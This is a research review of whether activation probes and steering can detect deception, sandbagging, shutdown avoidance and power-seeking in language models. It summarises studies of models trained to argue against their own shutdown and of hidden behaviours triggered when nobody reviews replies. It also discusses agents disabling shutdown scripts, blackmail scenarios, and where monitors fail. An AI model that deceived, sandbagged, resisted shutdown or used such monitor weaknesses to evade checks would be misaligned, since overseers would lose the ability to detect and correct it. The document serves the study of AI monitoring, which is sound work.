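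The training labels record which instruction the model received, and a model can disobey, so they also leave open what the probes detect. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may have contained no deception, because the model had answered correctly despite its instruction. The probes detected these examples about as well as successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.998 and 1.000 for one with 27 billion. The probes were detecting the state that a deceptive instruction puts a model in, whether or not the model then lied.

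For some purposes that is what a developer wants, since attempted deception matters even if it fails. But when a model deceives without such an instruction, a probe will catch it only if the model is in a similar state. The insider-trading result is evidence that this can happen, because Llama itself chose whether to admit what it had done.

Other tests suggest that the state is tied to what the situation calls for. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A buyer asks whether the company knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*,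 Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) similarly report that many of the eight earlier probes they tested tracked whether a reply obeyed its instructions, or how likely the reply was, more than whether it was true.

### Two thousand probes and the choice of instruction

If the probe learns from the instructions, their wording should strongly affect its performance. Across Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the wording explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the set of facts explained only 2.5% and the rule for choosing tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

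The share of variance that a choice explains depends on how widely each choice was varied and on the test data. Natarajan and colleagues tried three layers on Gemma and scored the Gemma probes on examples from three of their ten datasets. The layer can make a large difference on other data. Al Zami and colleagues found that, for the lies about hazardous knowledge, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.936 at layer 40.

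To find better instructions, Natarajan and colleagues then had a language model write pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffing, forgery and concealment. The concealment pair contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding how one knows it. They added 34 rewordings of the general honest-or-dishonest contrast and seven control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking.

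The single pair that did best on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC across the ten test datasets from the original pair's 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

| Test dataset | Original pair | Best type for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
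| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results, so some of the gain must be luck. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.65 on a dataset of about 200 replies, where chance moves a measured AUROC by roughly 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring probe would score about 0.72 on average, despite being no better than the rest. In practice, luck adds less than this because the probes score the same replies and their errors are correlated.

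Natarajan and colleagues tested how much of the advantage was real by splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception that the monitor is supposed to catch.

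Their synthetic experiment removed that requirement. For each of the 16 types, they generated replies in which a model either did or did not deceive in that particular way, using prompts worded differently from the training instructions, so they knew in advance which probe matched. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception beforehand therefore helps a developer choose a probe, but less than the AUROCs of 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes suggest, because many other probes also did well on those types. Six of the 16 probes also gave such strongly correlated scores that they probably rely on much the same direction. The synthetic lies came from explicit requests to deceive in a specified way, much like the training data. A developer who doesn't know what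 form a model's unprompted deception will take can't choose the matching probe.

Even the ceiling is well below the score of a probe trained on other examples from the test dataset itself, which was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The gap shows how much performance is lost in transfer, though it may overstate the loss. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use every quirk of that dataset, and some of the datasets are tiny. One has 54 examples, so holding out a fifth leaves about 11 for testing.

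### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Deception probes can transfer well to lies about new subjects. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about others. The AUROC was 1.0 in every cross-subject test. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

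A tougher test is to train a probe on each of several datasets and test it on all the others. A 2026 forum post reports this test on five open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, using three of the datasets from the original study: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

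The post is one person's work without peer review, and its set-up made the probes' task harder. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing another model's lies. A preliminary check scored 0.9365, just short of the post's minimum of 0.94. But Al Zami and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B on replies it had mostly written, so a large model reading its own words doesn't guarantee transfer either. Their probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5. For Qwen2.5-72B, the cross-dataset average was only 0.559.

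The scores far below 0.5 are the most informative. In the forum post, probes trained on role-play gave AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would land near 0.5. These probes had learned something that is strongly related to sandbagging but points the wrong way. One way this can happen is that the score combines two features,

score = a·d + b·f,

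where d measures deception and f measures something that accompanies it in the training data, such as a flat denial. On a new dataset, the average score of the deceptive replies minus that of the honest ones is

Δ = a·Δd + b·Δf,

where Δd and Δf are the differences in each feature. If the deceptive replies in the new dataset contain fewer denials than the honest ones, Δf is negative, and a large enough b makes the whole difference negative. When the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the AUROC is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.157 then means that the deceptive replies score about 1.4 standard deviations lower than the honest ones.

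Multiplying every score by −1 would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but nobody could know to do this without labelled examples from the new dataset. A monitor with reversed scores is worse than none because it directs reviewers to the honest replies.

More varied training data helps probes transfer. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on all but one dataset, the average score on the one left out rose from 0.732 to 0.850. Giving probes access to more layers helps less reliably. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that adding layers did not always improve detection of types of lie absent from training, although using larger probes did.

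### Keeping only the directions that transfer

If a failing probe mixes a feature that transfers with others that don't, a researcher could try to remove the others before training. Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal component analysis for this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The method finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a component, and researchers can train a probe on a handful of components instead of all 4,096 entries of the activation vector.

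Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play replies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. To see whether a good set of components exists, they first started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 most improved the score on the test dataset, stopping when no addition helped. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-play, but used labelled examples from the test dataset to choose the components. The search selected between 8 and 15 components on average, and the resulting probes performed almost as well as those trained directly on the test dataset.

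This search can't work as a detection method because it needs labels that a developer lacks. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried choosing components by their meaning. For each component, they showed a language model the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got a rating above 6. The 19 that got a 6 in two separate runs became the probe's inputs.

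| Components the probe could use | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, in which the trader is asked outright about the inside information, the ordinary probe scored 0.874 and selection improved on that only slightly. Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search on the insider-trading report and 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did worse on both, so the benefit doesn't come only from using fewer inputs.

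Yoo and Skapars argue that the components that transfer encode deception more abstractly, but the evidence is mixed. One of these components does contrast denying or deflecting with giving details, but two of the five that helped on more than one test dataset received low ratings. The model described one as a contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of project status, although the search had picked it for both the insider-trading report and sandbagging. The description may have missed something the component encodes, or the component may have helped on both by coincidence. Yoo and Skapars studied one model and one training dataset, and they did not test whether altering these components changes the model's behaviour.

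Al Zami and colleagues restricted the direction differently, without using labelled lies. They averaged Llama's activations while it played 12 deceptive characters and subtracted the average for 13 honest ones. The resulting direction averaged 0.916 across datasets, against 0.732 for ordinary probes. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, the same method scored 0.453, below the ordinary probes' 0.559. Even on Llama, it scored 0.721 when a lie and an honest reply were both the sentence "I do not know the answer", which is within the range that random directions reached. The direction had responded largely to the wording of denials, and in this test the wording was identical.

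### Why sandbagging is easy in one study and hard in another

Four of these studies tested a probe on sandbagging and got very different results.

| Study | Model | Training data | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | instruction pairs | 22 of 80 | at least 0.96 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | instruction pairs | 20 of 42 | 0.518 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | role-play | 15 of 32 | 0.606 |
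| Forum post | Llama-3.1-8B | role-play | about 9 of 32 | 0.157 |

Pooling probably doesn't explain most of the spread, because all four averaged over the reply's tokens. However, Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens when they trained their probes. If they also did so in testing, a short multiple-choice answer would have lost much of its content. They found that the choice of tokens hardly matters, but this doesn't settle the question because the three datasets they used did not include sandbagging.

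Model size could explain the results in the first two rows, which share a training method. It could also explain results on the role-play dataset, where the original probe scored 0.964 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Bajwa and Poesio's best version scored 0.706 on the 8-billion-parameter one. A larger model may represent deception more consistently across situations. The labels may also be worse for small models, because a model told to underperform may give a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

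Model size can't explain the difference between the last two rows, which come from the same model. The choice of layer is a plausible cause, since Al Zami and colleagues saw a jump from 0.109 to 0.936 between two layers. But depth alone isn't enough to explain it, because the layer in the forum post was chosen to match the relative depth at which the original probe worked well in the larger model. The examples also differ. Yoo and Skapars counted 375 honest and 246 deceptive sandbagging replies after dropping ambiguous ones, compared with 512 and 420 in the forum post.

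The training data matter as well. The sandbagging test instructs the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others, so it resembles the instruction pairs more than it resembles role-play, in which a character has a reason to lie. Role-play replies are also free text, while sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Probes may also be able to predict the sandbagging labels from something other than deception. Those trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in all five of the forum post's models, including one with only 1 billion parameters. If the instruction singles out certain kinds of question, a probe could succeed by recognising those kinds.

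Model size, layer and training data probably all affect a probe's score, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. A score of 0.96 for one combination is probably a poor guide to the score for another. Probes do not transfer reliably even within deception, where researchers have the most data. Anyone who adapts the method to shutdown avoidance will therefore need at least two sets of shutdown examples, built in different ways, to train a probe on one and test it on the other.

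## Detecting shutdown avoidance and self-preservation

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether probes can detect shutdown avoidance. It tests one set of probes on five kinds of misbehaviour, including self-preservation. Most of the other evidence comes from steering experiments, which test whether shifting a model's activations along a direction can change what the model says about its own shutdown.

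### Eighteen indicators for five behaviours

A single probe for self-preservation has to cover, with one direction, behaviour as different as pleading with a user and copying files to another server. Zhou and colleagues instead list 18 smaller steps in a model's thinking, which they call misalignment indicators, and use linear probes to detect them in the model's activations. The indicators span self-preservation, strategic deception, sandbagging, covert sabotage of code, and sycophancy.

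Two invented indicators show why this might help. A model that resists replacement might first detect a conflict between the operator's plan and its own goal, then look for a way to hide its actions. A model that sabotages code would also need to hide its actions. If hiding produces similar activations in both cases, examples of sabotage can help train a probe that also works on self-preservation, for which examples are scarce. That similarity is an assumption, and the poor transfer of probes between different kinds of lie is a reason to doubt it.

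Indicators are also as hard to label as motives, because a log of commands doesn't show them. Zhou and colleagues built their training set with an automated pipeline that follows a "meta-plan" to write multi-turn conversations. If the pipeline tends to express an indicator in the same few phrases, a probe can learn those phrases instead of the indicator.

Testing on conversations from other sources guards against this. Zhou and colleagues' test suite combined conversations in which an automated tool drew out the misbehaviour, existing misalignment benchmarks, and harmless natural conversations. Across all five behaviours, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on the out-of-distribution benchmarks and a low false positive rate on the harmless conversations. A strong language model judging the same material did about as well, so much of the misbehaviour was probably visible in the text. The result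 suggests that probes could replace an expensive judge, but it is weak evidence that they would catch self-preservation that is not visible in the transcript.

The AUROC of 0.935 is also pooled across five behaviours, so it could hide a poor result for one of them. If each behaviour contributes the same number of positives and all five share the same negatives, the pooled AUROC is the average of the five separate ones. For example, four behaviours at 0.99 and a fifth at 0.715 would average 0.935.

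Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists separate AUROC scores for the paper by Zhou and colleagues: 0.985 for sandbagging, 0.959 for code sabotage, 0.956 for self-preservation, 0.930 for sycophancy and 0.817 for strategic deception. If these are the probes' scores, self-preservation was easier to detect than strategic deception. But Wizwand doesn't identify the method that produced them. Its pooled score of 0.93 is close to the paper's 0.935 but covers a mix of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so the scores could come from the probes or from a method the paper compared them with.

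The listing also labels these test sets "in-distribution", but the abstract includes automatically elicited conversations in its out-of-distribution suite. Both descriptions could be right if the tests cover the same behaviours as the training set but a different tool generated the conversations. A score of 0.956 would then show that the indicators transfer to new conversations about a behaviour already in the training set. To test whether they generalise to a new behaviour, researchers would have to train them without any self-preservation conversations and then test them on those conversations.

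Anyone who uses 18 probes must also decide how to turn 18 scores into one alarm. The simplest rule is to raise it whenever any probe fires. If each probe flagged 1% of harmless conversations and their errors were independent, this rule would flag

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

of them. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%. Related probes tend to make the same mistakes, so the real total would be lower than 17%, but it would still exceed the rate for a single probe. Averaging the 18 scores avoids this problem but weakens the signal from a behaviour that sets off only two or three indicators. A second classifier could learn which indicators matter for self-preservation, but it would need labelled examples of self-preservation, and the shortage of those was a reason for using shared indicators in the first place.

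The choice of indicators also affects what a developer can conclude from an alarm. If the indicators respond to every kind of misbehaviour, the developer can conclude only that something is wrong. To identify self-preservation specifically, the monitor needs an indicator, or a combination of indicators, that sabotage and sandbagging don't set off.

### Steering what a model says about its survival

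In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues published a steering method called contrastive activation addition. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the method starts from hundreds of pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, where only one answer in each pair shows a given behaviour. The steering direction is the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the behaviour and those that don't. The original study covered seven behaviours in chat versions of Llama 2, including "survival instinct" and "corrigibility".

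The questions measure less than these names imply. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which uses the same two categories, defines survival instinct as the model's expressed preference for self-preservation, continued operation or avoiding shutdown, and corrigibility as whether it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by authorised operators. Both categories come from the questionnaires of Perez and colleagues. The model only picks an answer, so the labels record expressed preferences.

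Several groups reused the two behaviours in 2026. *COLD-Steer* (2026) proposes a different steering method and includes the mean-difference direction as a comparison. On the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the survival-instinct score was 0.72 at every steering strength from 0.01 to 2. Since a strength of 0.01 should hardly affect the model, 0.72 is presumably close to the score without steering. The corrigibility score rose from 0.58 at the lowest strength to 0.62 at a strength of 1, then returned to 0.58 at 2. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 0.02, as they would be on a test of 50 questions, so the temporary rise probably amounts to two answers.

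These tiny effects don't show that the original method fails, because Rimsky and colleagues steered chat models and *COLD-Steer* steered a base model here. A score based on which answer the model picks can also miss a change in how strongly it leans towards that answer. *OPIUM* (2026) therefore measures probabilities on 80 held-out questions for each of the two behaviours:

score = P(target) / (P(target) + P(neutral)),

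where the target is the answer that exhibits the behaviour and the neutral answer does not. If steering raised this score from 0.55 to 0.90 on some question, the model would pick the same answer as before, and a count of answers would show no effect. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, also measure the probability of the target answer in their multiple-choice tests, and they steer both towards and away from the behaviour.

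*OPIUM* concentrates on survival instinct and corrigibility because steering them had strong side effects. It measures these by giving the steered model 320 harmful requests and counting how many it no longer refuses. These side effects suggest that the directions affect more than how a model responds to shutdown. A probe using one of these directions to monitor conversations might respond partly to whether the model was about to refuse a request.

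Pham and colleagues raise another difficulty, which also applies to detection. A mean difference measures only a shift in the average. Suppose the activations of models that accept shutdown cluster around one point, while those of models that resist it lie far away on either side. The two averages could then be equal and θ would be zero, although a classifier that measured distance from the centre would separate the classes easily. Nobody has shown that shutdown avoidance follows this pattern, but a weak mean-difference result doesn't rule out a detectable signal.

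### The choice between KEEP and STOP

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* combines steering with a detector. The detector flags prompts that concern shutdown, and steering is limited to those prompts, where it can change the model's choice between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP.

The study derives its steering direction without contrast pairs. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Let h be the activation at layer 10 for the last token of the prompt. The gradient

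g = ∇ₕ (z_KEEP − z_STOP)

is the direction in which a small change to h most increases the KEEP answer's logit relative to the STOP answer's. Averaging the gradients over 24 training scenarios and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a direction v. The system steers by subtracting a multiple of v from h, which should push the model towards STOP.

If the model already prefers STOP, the system does not steer it. Otherwise, the system tries five steering strengths, from 1% to 20% of the length of h, and uses the smallest one that changes the answer to STOP. The probability of KEEP must also fall, and the two valid answers must together keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02. Without these checks, steering could appear to work by making the model incoherent.

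The held-out test had 192 scenarios. A quarter described the shutdown of Qwen itself, a quarter described the shutdown of another process, and half were controls unrelated to shutdown. Each scenario appeared twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. Steering changed 2 of the 192 answers to shutdown prompts, or about 1%, and none of the answers to controls. The success rate must be higher among prompts where Qwen had chosen KEEP, because steering wasn't needed where it had already chosen STOP. But each change occurred in only one of the two answer orders, so the order probably influenced the choice as well.

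Steering also changed two answers on a smaller validation set. All four changes were in scenarios where Qwen itself faced shutdown, but this is weak evidence that the direction is specific to self-preservation. If each change had been equally likely to involve Qwen or another process, all four would have involved Qwen one time in 16. The study's stated limitations include the lack of a comparison in which another direction gets the same five attempts, so some of the success may come from trying repeatedly.

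The detector did better, but it detects something else. It is a classifier with 50 inputs drawn from layers 6, 10 and 18. Of these, 32 are principal components of the activations, and the other 18 are scores for six concepts, such as survival and stopping, at each of the three layers. These scores come from the Jacobian lens, a technique for estimating which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. The detector found 72 of the 96 held-out shutdown scenarios (75% recall) and flagged 8 of the 96 controls (a false positive rate of about 8%).

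Every scenario about shutdown counted as a positive, regardless of which process faced shutdown or which answer Qwen chose. These are topic labels, so the results don't show whether the detector can distinguish resistance from compliance. Such a detector can work in the steering system, which checks the model's answer separately, but it isn't enough to monitor for shutdown avoidance on its own.

### Why a direction that steers may not detect

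A direction can work for steering but not for detection, or for detection but not for steering. Suppose again that activations have two entries. Raising the first makes the model choose KEEP, but this entry hardly varies across ordinary transcripts, where the model's choices depend on other parts of the network. Steering along (1, 0) therefore changes the model's answers, while a probe along (1, 0) does no better than guessing. The second entry is high whenever the model resists and low whenever it complies, but later layers ignore it. A probe along (0, 1) therefore separates resisting from complying perfectly, even though steering along (0, 1) has no effect.

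Bajwa and Poesio found a less extreme version of this in a real model. To make steering effects comparable, they rescaled their directions so that one unit of steering moved the average activation of one class onto that of the other. For all three of their behaviours, the fitting method that gave the better detector gave the worse steering direction. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. They didn't test shutdown avoidance, but their results give little reason to choose a shutdown-avoidance detector by how well it steers.

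Agents also act in situations unlike a questionnaire, so a direction that separates two answers to a questionnaire could fail to detect shutdown avoidance in an agent. In a question about survival instinct, shutdown is mentioned and the model is asked what it prefers. An agent that renames a shutdown script in the middle of a maths task hasn't been asked about either, and another agent might write that it accepts being switched off and then disable the script anyway.

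### Models trained to argue against shutdown

To measure such errors, researchers need transcripts in which they know whether the model is resisting. Two groups have produced models that can generate such transcripts, but neither group tested a probe on its models.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. They wanted to know whether a model picks up a behaviour more broadly when its training examples include the reasons for it. The training data were single replies, in three versions:

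- In the "one-shot" version, GPT-4.1 wrote replies from a description of the behaviour.
- In the "rewrite" version, GPT-4.1 revised those replies to make the model's own stake in continuing explicit. Asked whether it is alive, the model answers that it is not alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.
- The "stripped" version removes the first-person stake from the rewritten replies. They still recommend keeping the system and still mention practical losses.

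de la Fuente and Conmy then tested the trained models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation. Another model, acting as an auditor, talked to the trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge rated the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. In one scenario, the model runs a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asks for a short incident note and says that they don't want a pitch, but the model recommends keeping itself available throughout the migration. The judge gave this an 8, for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. The rewrite version had the highest average score.

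A researcher could run a self-preservation probe on these transcripts and check whether its scores rise with the judge's. Comparing the rewrite and stripped models would be particularly useful, because both learned to recommend their own continuation but only one learned to present it as a personal stake. A probe that scored both equally would probably be detecting the recommendation. With only 36 transcripts from each model, though, chance alone would move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.07.

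The model also absorbed GPT-4.1's writing style, so a probe might detect that style instead of self-preservation. De la Fuente and Conmy made another set of rewrites with Qwen3.5-4B itself, which would reduce this problem, but the resulting model was less self-preserving. In a different model with a different trained behaviour, they found that later training on harmless data could erase the behaviour without damaging the model's abilities. If this also worked for self-preservation, researchers could add a further control by comparing a probe's scores before and after the behaviour disappeared. A probe whose scores stayed high afterwards would be detecting traces of the original training.

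### A hidden behaviour and its control

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a harder case by training a version of Qwen3-8B to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its replies. A control model had similar training but never shows the behaviour. They made four more pairs of models with the same trigger, for sycophancy, omitting risks, laziness and impulsive advice.

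Kane and colleagues tried ten ordinary prompting methods to draw out the hidden behaviour. Five put words into the start of the model's reply, and five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. The researchers collected 100 replies from each model with each method. In each case, the model with the hidden behaviour and its control revealed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

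Limited-parameter fine-tuning did separate them. The auditor trains both models on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, but updates only a random fraction p of their parameters. A model that already has the behaviour needs a smaller change to show it everywhere, so it should learn faster. To compare models that differ in how readily they learn, Kane and colleagues divide the behaviour score e after limited training by the score after training every parameter:

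R = e(p) / e(1)

The shutdown-avoidance experiment used 450 training examples and 100 training steps. When 5% of the parameters were updated, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster than the control to argue against shutdown in general. Neither model learned anything when too few parameters were updated, and both learned the behaviour when too many were.

The method also identified which behaviour a model was hiding. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviours. In four of the models, updating 5% of the parameters brought out nearly the full behaviour, but only when the training examples matched what the model already did. The exception was laziness, which all five models were slow to learn.

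Unlike a probe, limited-parameter fine-tuning alters the model, and its result applies to the model as a whole, so it can't flag a particular conversation. The auditor must also guess which behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

Their pairs would nevertheless make a good probe test. A researcher would give both models the same prompts about shutdown, with and without the trigger, and average the probe's scores in each of the four conditions. The relevant quantity is how much more the trigger raises the score in the model with the hidden behaviour than in its control:

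I = (hidden, trigger − hidden, no trigger) − (control, trigger − control, no trigger)

The table shows invented scores for three probes.

| What the probe detects | Hidden, trigger | Hidden, no trigger | Control, trigger | Control, no trigger | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The wording of the trigger | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Traces of the extra training | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

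All three probes score 4 when the hidden behaviour is active, so a researcher who tested only that condition could not tell them apart. The subtraction removes any effect the trigger has on both models, and any difference between the models that is present with or without the trigger.

The probe might still respond to the model recognising the trigger, because the model with the hidden behaviour has learned that the trigger matters. The other four models can help check this, since they learned the same trigger for different behaviours. A shutdown-avoidance probe shouldn't respond when the trigger makes a model lazy. Prompts that combine the trigger with an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would also show whether the probe fires when the model has no shutdown to resist.

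The choice of which tokens to probe also matters. Once the model has begun to argue against its shutdown, a text monitor can detect the argument in the reply. A probe that detects shutdown avoidance at the last token of the prompt would give a warning before there is any reply to monitor.

### Agents that could interfere with a real shutdown

No published study appears to have tested a probe on an agent that interferes with a working shutdown mechanism. The nearest test, which involves blackmail, is in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. The paper examines whether signals in a model's activations can warn of harmful conduct before it happens, and reports negative results for three methods on three model families.

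The first method used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model, with an AUROC of 1.000. But much like the probe in the third row of the table above, it did not show when either model was about to misbehave. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where researchers started an unsafe reply and Qwen continued it.

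The second method trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of similar unsafe openings. The probes picked up the prompt's subject area. The third used emotion directions in Gemma 3 27B to read its activations and to steer it, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to carry out blackmail. The directions were interpretable and steering along them had effects, but neither property made them reliable warnings. Blackmail is a different behaviour from shutdown avoidance, so a shutdown probe might do better. But it would face the same problem, because an agent about to disable a shutdown script has read the same notice as one about to comply.

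A direct test would need an open model and enough runs in which the model has clearly registered that shutdown has priority but interferes anyway. Such runs can be rare, so researchers could create them by adapting Kane and colleagues' design. They would train one agent to disable the shutdown script when a trigger appears and a control agent to allow the shutdown. They would label the runs from the command log, and the probe would have to distinguish the two agents using only activations from before the first command that touched the script.

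## Detecting power-seeking

Unlike shutdown avoidance, which follows an announced or attempted shutdown, power-seeking has no recognisable starting point. An agent can gather permissions, money or influence at any stage of a task, usually as an ordinary part of its work. Researchers have found directions associated with power in models' activations and used them to steer models, but have rarely measured how well those directions detect power-seeking.

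### The first power direction

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) extracted directions from open chat models for concepts such as honesty, utility and power. For power, they used a dataset of short scenarios ranked by how much power each involves. The dataset covers ten kinds of power, including military force, political office, expertise and the ability to reward people.

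They put each scenario into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of power in it, and saved the activation at the last token. They then paired the scenarios, subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, and rescaled the differences to the same length. They took the first principal component of these differences as the power direction, and used the labels to determine which end of it meant more power. The directions generalised better when the paired scenarios differed greatly in power.

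The power direction classified held-out examples with 72.5% accuracy, the lowest of the five concepts compared. Accuracy was 81.0% for utility, 85.0% for morality, 90.7% for risk and 92.6% for probability. The datasets may differ in difficulty, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that models represent power less clearly than risk. A more serious limitation is that the direction measures how much power a scenario contains, not whether anyone is seeking it. A story about a president signing a routine bill should score high, although nobody in it is seeking power.

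To track a model's own inclination, Zou and colleagues recommend a different contrast, in which the model pretends to be either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one. Because these descriptions also differ in docility, the resulting direction may partly encode obedience. To show that it works as a monitor, they give an example in which the power-seeking indicator rose when a model considered threatening children with a gun for money. A similar indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply, and the researchers warn that it may not track intent. They report no AUROC or false positive rate for detecting power-seeking.

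They did measure whether they could change it. They trained small sets of extra weights to shift the activations of two Llama 2 chat models, then had the models play 30 text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores agents on both harmful conduct and success.

| Model | Control | Power | Immorality | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | towards power and immorality | 108.0 | 110.0 | 16.8 |
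| 7B | none | 106.2 | 100.2 | 19.5 |
| 7B | away from both | 100.0 | 93.5 | 19.4 |
| 13B | towards power and immorality | 105.5 | 97.6 | 17.6 |
| 13B | none | 105.4 | 96.6 | 17.7 |
| 13B | away from both | 99.9 | 92.4 | 18.8 |

Pushing the models away from power lowered their power scores by 5.8% and 5.2%. Pushing them towards it raised the scores by 1.7% in the smaller model and 0.1% in the larger one, which could easily be noise.

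Even the larger changes are weak evidence about power-seeking alone, because the training prompts contrasted a "power-seeking and immoral" character with a "power-aversive and moral" one. The agents may have gained less power because they were behaving more morally. The training also combined these prompts with general instructions instead of the power scenarios, so the games didn't test the direction that had scored 72.5%.

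The power score is also broad. It adds up physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and influence on social status, whether or not the player needs them (*Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025). When the models' power fell, their rewards hardly changed or even rose, which suggests that some of that power was unnecessary, but the score can't separate that part from the power they needed.

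### Steering fifty behaviours

Later work suggests that power-seeking is unusually easy to produce by steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, from typing double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to draw it out and five to draw out its opposite or something neutral, and combined every prompt with 20 questions. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15 as the steering direction. GPT-4.1 scored the steered replies from 0 to 100, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

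Power-seeking, hallucination and sycophancy showed the largest gains over a baseline in which the researchers told the model to role-play the trait. Hallucination gained more than 60 points. The paper shows the gain for power-seeking only in a chart and doesn't define the trait or give its rubric, so readers can't tell whether the judge looked for unneeded acquisition or for talk of domination.

A large gain can also reflect a weak baseline. If a model often fails to play a power-hungry character when prompted, its prompted score will be low and steering will have more room to improve on it. Across all the misalignment behaviours, steering averaged 71.3 and prompting 69.4. The average gain was only 1.9 points, so large gains on some behaviours must have been accompanied by losses on others.

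Steering also made the replies less relevant and less coherent. Across all 50 behaviours, relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may have given higher scores to exaggerated answers.

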